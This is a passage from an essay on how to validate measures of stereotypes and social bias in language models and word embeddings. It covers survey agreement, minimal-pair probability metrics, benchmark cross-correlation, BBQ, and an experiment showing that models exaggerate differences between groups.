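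Researchers usually interpret the agreement by assuming that two of the links are sound. Joseph and Morgan draw two conclusions from the same correlations. They write that the agreement supports using embeddings as a measure for those studying culture, and suggests to those worried about bias that embeddings contain many social biases. The first conclusion is about c and the second about b, and each depends on assuming the other.

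Ostrow and Lopez use the agreement they attribute to StereoMap to validate the stereotype content model as a way to measure stereotypes in language models. They then use agreement with their own survey as evidence that the language models reproduce stereotypes. This order is sensible in principle, but the StereoMap results of Jeoung and colleagues are too weak to validate the stereotype content model for this use.

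In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021), Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko placed crowdworkers' stereotypes of 24 groups on a map of warmth and competence, and compared the positions with findings from psychological surveys. Most positions matched the survey findings. Where they didn't, the researchers read the text and judged the positions reasonable. They suggest, for example, that words like "dangerous" and "violent" imply some ability to carry out goals, which the competence scale picks up. They then considered the method validated. Reading the text is a good way to find out why the positions differ from the surveys, but the researchers treated agreement as evidence for the method without treating disagreement as evidence against it. In a fairer test, they would have stated in advance which positions would show that the method was wrong.

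### A model trained to avoid stereotypes

The problem is worst for the models that people most want to audit. Suppose a developer trains a model until it no longer links some groups with power more than others. An accurate measure of the model's associations should then stop agreeing with the survey. But a faulty measure that reflects how often each group's name appears in political news would still agree with it, because the training didn't change those frequencies.

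| Group | Survey rating of power | Valid measure, before training | Valid measure, after training | Faulty measure, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| C | 55 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| D | 40 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| E | 30 | −0.60 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Correlation with survey** | | **0.97** | **0.00** | **0.94** |

Anyone who chose a measure by its fit to the survey would choose the faulty one and conclude that the training had failed.

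If training had halved every association instead of removing it, the valid measure would still correlate with the survey at 0.97, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. To detect the change, an auditor would need to look at the slope (how much the score changes for each point on the survey scale), which would have fallen by half.

The argument applies to measures of a model's own associations. If researchers instead ask how society sees certain groups, a well-informed model should agree with the survey whether or not it treats those groups differently in other contexts. Low agreement here suggests that the model is wrong about public opinion or that its answers are too polite to reflect it.

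Bolukbasi and colleagues altered a word embedding to remove gender bias, and the measure's results for occupations in that embedding have a correlation of 0.05 with survey ratings. Joseph and Morgan usually take a low correlation to mean that the measure is inaccurate, but here they take it as a sign that the removal worked, because they know how the embedding was altered. However, the measure uses the same direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed, so it was bound to find little bias. Joseph and Morgan cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who argued that such methods hide gender bias without removing it. If they are right, the embedding's gender bias was still high and the measure had stopped detecting it.

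Researchers could separate the two by changing a model's associations on purpose. They could train copies of a small model on text with different amounts of an invented stereotype, such as made-up groups always described as powerful, and check whether the scores rise with the amount. This test needs no survey because the researchers know what they put in.

### Where survey agreement is enough

Some uses don't require separating the three links. A historian who wants to know what people in the 1950s thought of bankers can use any score that predicts what a survey would have found. Correlation with existing surveys measures this directly, whether the errors come from the text, the embedding or the formula. Joseph and Morgan give practical reasons for wanting such a substitute: there are tens of thousands of words for kinds of people, historical surveys are sparse, and surveys can't easily capture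 how beliefs change with context. A correlation found for one set of groups and one kind of text may still not hold for others.

Survey agreement also helps in choosing among measures on one fixed model. The survey and the model are the same for every measure, so a and b don't change, and the ratio of two correlations estimates the ratio of the two measures' c. On RoBERTa, for example, the sensitivity test reached 0.199 and the contextualized embedding test 0.019. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, so Cao and colleagues can conclude that the sensitivity test measures RoBERTa's stereotypes better. They can't tell from the sensitivity test's lower score on BERT whether BERT has weaker stereotypes or the test works less well on BERT.

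This defence has two conditions. First, the model must have learned a fair amount of the stereotype, because if b is near zero, all measures will score near zero and their ranking will be due to chance. Second, the measures' agreement with the ratings must come from the model being tested. If a chat model rates the warmth of that model's stories and can see the group's name, its ratings may reflect its own stereotype of the group. Fraser and colleagues replaced group names with "these people" for this reason. Choosing templates by their fit to the ratings causes a similar problem.

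### Testing a measure on ovens and freezers

Associations that nobody disputes allow a more direct test of c. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) use them in *The Missing Minimal Pair* because they consider a "gold label" for the strength of a stereotype difficult, if not impossible, to obtain.

A common method compares the probability of one statement about two groups, but it can give contradictory results. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, "are good at math" has an average log probability per token of −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls" (higher means more probable), so the model appears to link girls with being good at maths. But "are bad at math" gets −3.26 after "Boys" and −2.78 after "Girls", so the model also appears to link girls with being bad at it. Across nine model variants and four languages, such contradictions affected 17% to 30% of the stereotypes.

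Their solution is to subtract one comparison from the other:

bias = (boys − girls for "good at math") − (boys − girls for "bad at math")

Here the difference is −0.33 − (−0.48), or 0.15. The positive number means that the model associates being good at maths, rather than bad at it, more with boys than with girls. The single comparison gave the opposite result because both statements, the positive and the negative, are more probable after "Girls". Cao and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting the score for "powerless" from the score for "powerful", but many later benchmarks use only one statement.

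A second metric is the mutual information between group and statement, or how much knowing the group helps predict which statement follows. It considers only the two statements and converts their log probabilities into a probability of "good" for each group, which is about 0.53 for boys and 0.49 for girls. The mutual information is 0 if these probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit, and in this example it is about 0.001 bits. Because it has no sign, it can't show whether a model has the stereotype or its reverse.

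To test the metrics, Stepanova and colleagues used the McRae norms, a 2005 collection of the features that 30 people listed for each of many everyday things. They picked 12 pairs of opposite features, such as hot and cold, with a median of 17 things per pair. They compared the probabilities of sentences like "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold" to predict which feature people had listed.

They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve. For hot and cold, this is the chance that a randomly chosen hot thing gets a higher score for "hot" than a randomly chosen cold one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They report strong results for all nine model variants, though not for every pair of features. Warm and cool was harder, perhaps because the list contains few clear opposites. Most of the items are clothing, such as parkas, pajamas and earmuffs, which people might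 also struggle to order.

This test can isolate flaws in the measure, which no survey of stereotypes can do. People agree that ovens are hot, and any decent language model has learned it, so a and b are both close to 1, and a poor result would almost certainly be due to the measure. Kurita and colleagues used similar logic when they tested their score on flowers and insects.

A good result on this test is less conclusive about whether the metrics work for stereotypes. The labels have only two values, so the test shows that the metrics can distinguish ovens from freezers, but not that they can rank 25 groups by perceived warmth. Chat training may also make models avoid stating stereotypes, but it doesn't make them avoid saying that an oven is hot. The researchers report no result for the old single comparison on the same norms, so the test can't show that the new metrics are better, although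 the contradictions are a good argument that they are.

The researchers also measured how much the scores depend on wording. Language models wrote about ten paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "chatter constantly" for "talk a lot". The researchers split these at random into two halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 on average, depending on the metric, and the correlations were higher in English than in Chinese. If each half contained about five paraphrases, a single wording would have a reliability of roughly 0.25 to 0.3. Even survey ratings that matched the model's stereotypes perfectly would then correlate with scores from one wording at only about 0.5. Noise in the model's scores lowers the correlation in the same way as noise among raters, but adding wordings is much cheaper than adding raters.

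### Agreement with other measures

Psychologists have long used two further checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that a test should correlate with tests of similar things (convergent validity) and only with those (discriminant validity). Of the 445 language model benchmarks it reviewed, 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena.

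A survey comparison is a convergent check, but the same survey can also provide a discriminant one. A model's warmth scores should agree with people's warmth ratings more closely than with their competence ratings. The averages in Ostrow's thesis make it possible to calculate both for the seven groups:

| Rank correlation of the model's warmth ratings with | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
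| People's warmth ratings | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| People's competence ratings | −0.21 | −0.94 | −0.29 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pass this test. Gemini's warmth ratings have a correlation of −0.94 with people's competence ratings, but only 0.43 with their warmth ratings. Seven groups is a very small sample, but −0.94 is well beyond what chance would usually produce. Someone who saw only the 0.43 might have concluded that Gemini agreed moderately with people about warmth.

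Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. They ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. These correlations concern which models are more biased, while those in the survey studies concern which groups a model rates lower.

Bias benchmarks often agreed weakly with each other, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Bias can mean several things that needn't go together, so the researchers don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang respond to the general distrust of such measures by defining social bias explicitly and deriving five measures from a common framework. An explicit definition at least makes it possible to say whether two measures should agree.

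A benchmark's design affected its ranking of models more than the group it covered did. The gender and race versions of the same benchmark ranked models more similarly than the gender versions of different benchmarks did, which would be unexpected if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. When survey respondents and chat models answer on the same numbered scale, some of their agreement may also come from the shared format.

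Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

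In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict from a list of attributes whether someone earns over $50,000, and differences in the predictions by race and gender count as bias. Models that did well on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on this one, perhaps because they have learned more about actual inequality and their predictions reflect it. The analysis excluded DecodingTrust's separate stereotype benchmark because its scores no longer distinguished the better models from the average one.

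Comparing benchmark scores across many models can show that a score reflects reasoning or knowledge, which comparing a single model with a survey of people's views can't do. But comparisons across models have no outside standard, so benchmarks that all had the same flaw would still agree with each other.

A survey also can't show whether a model's answers are related to its behaviour. Nicolas and Caliskan tested this by using the characteristics that models listed to predict the stories those models wrote.

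### What people expect of a group and what its members say

None of these checks shows whether a stereotype describes the group accurately. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 86% of Ukrainians expected veterans to face psychological and emotional instability. Among veterans, the figure was 50.5%. A model could agree with either the public or the veterans, but neither figure measures how many veterans are actually unstable, since members can be wrong about their own group or reluctant to admit a problem.

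Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) experimentally compared perceived and actual differences between groups in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They used four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, none with an established meaning. They showed each of 300 Americans four of these images and asked for three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. Participants then said which groups they belonged to, such as Republicans or Democrats, and morning or night people.

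For each of the five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of both groups would answer. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B made the same predictions. The researchers then had a language model guess from each set of words which of the two groups it belonged to. If the groups' answers don't differ in any way the model recognises, it should be right about 50% of the time. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the guesser:

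| Groups | Members' own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions | Llama's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| Men and women | 53.8% | 74.8% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 97.0% | 85.7% |

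Except for extroverts and introverts, the groups' own answers were nearly indistinguishable. People predicted clear differences, and both models predicted larger ones. When Llama did the guessing, most figures were lower, but the order was the same.

A survey of perceptions alone would not have provided the data in the first column. Judged against people's predictions, both models would be right that the groups differ but would overstate the difference. Compared with what members actually said, the people and the models were all largely wrong. The right standard depends on the use. A study of stereotypes needs the predictions, while anyone using a model to stand in for Republican or Democratic respondents needs the members' own answers.

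The experiment probably exaggerates the perceived differences. The researchers falsely told the people making predictions that research had found significant differences between the groups, and gave the models the same prompt. Repeating the experiment without that claim would show how much of the gap it caused. The guesser is also a language model with its own stereotypes, so it picks out answers that fit them. It would miss real differences that don't match those stereotypes, and a classifier trained on part of the members' answers would be better at finding them.

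Zhao and colleagues put a participant's answers for three images into GPT-4o mini's prompt and had it predict that person's answers for a fourth. Their abstract calls this fine-tuning and says that the models still produced false stereotypes afterward. In fact, the predictions varied too little from person to person but, like the real answers, hardly differed between groups. The false differences appeared when the models had only a group's name, and most surveys in this literature also ask about groups by name alone.
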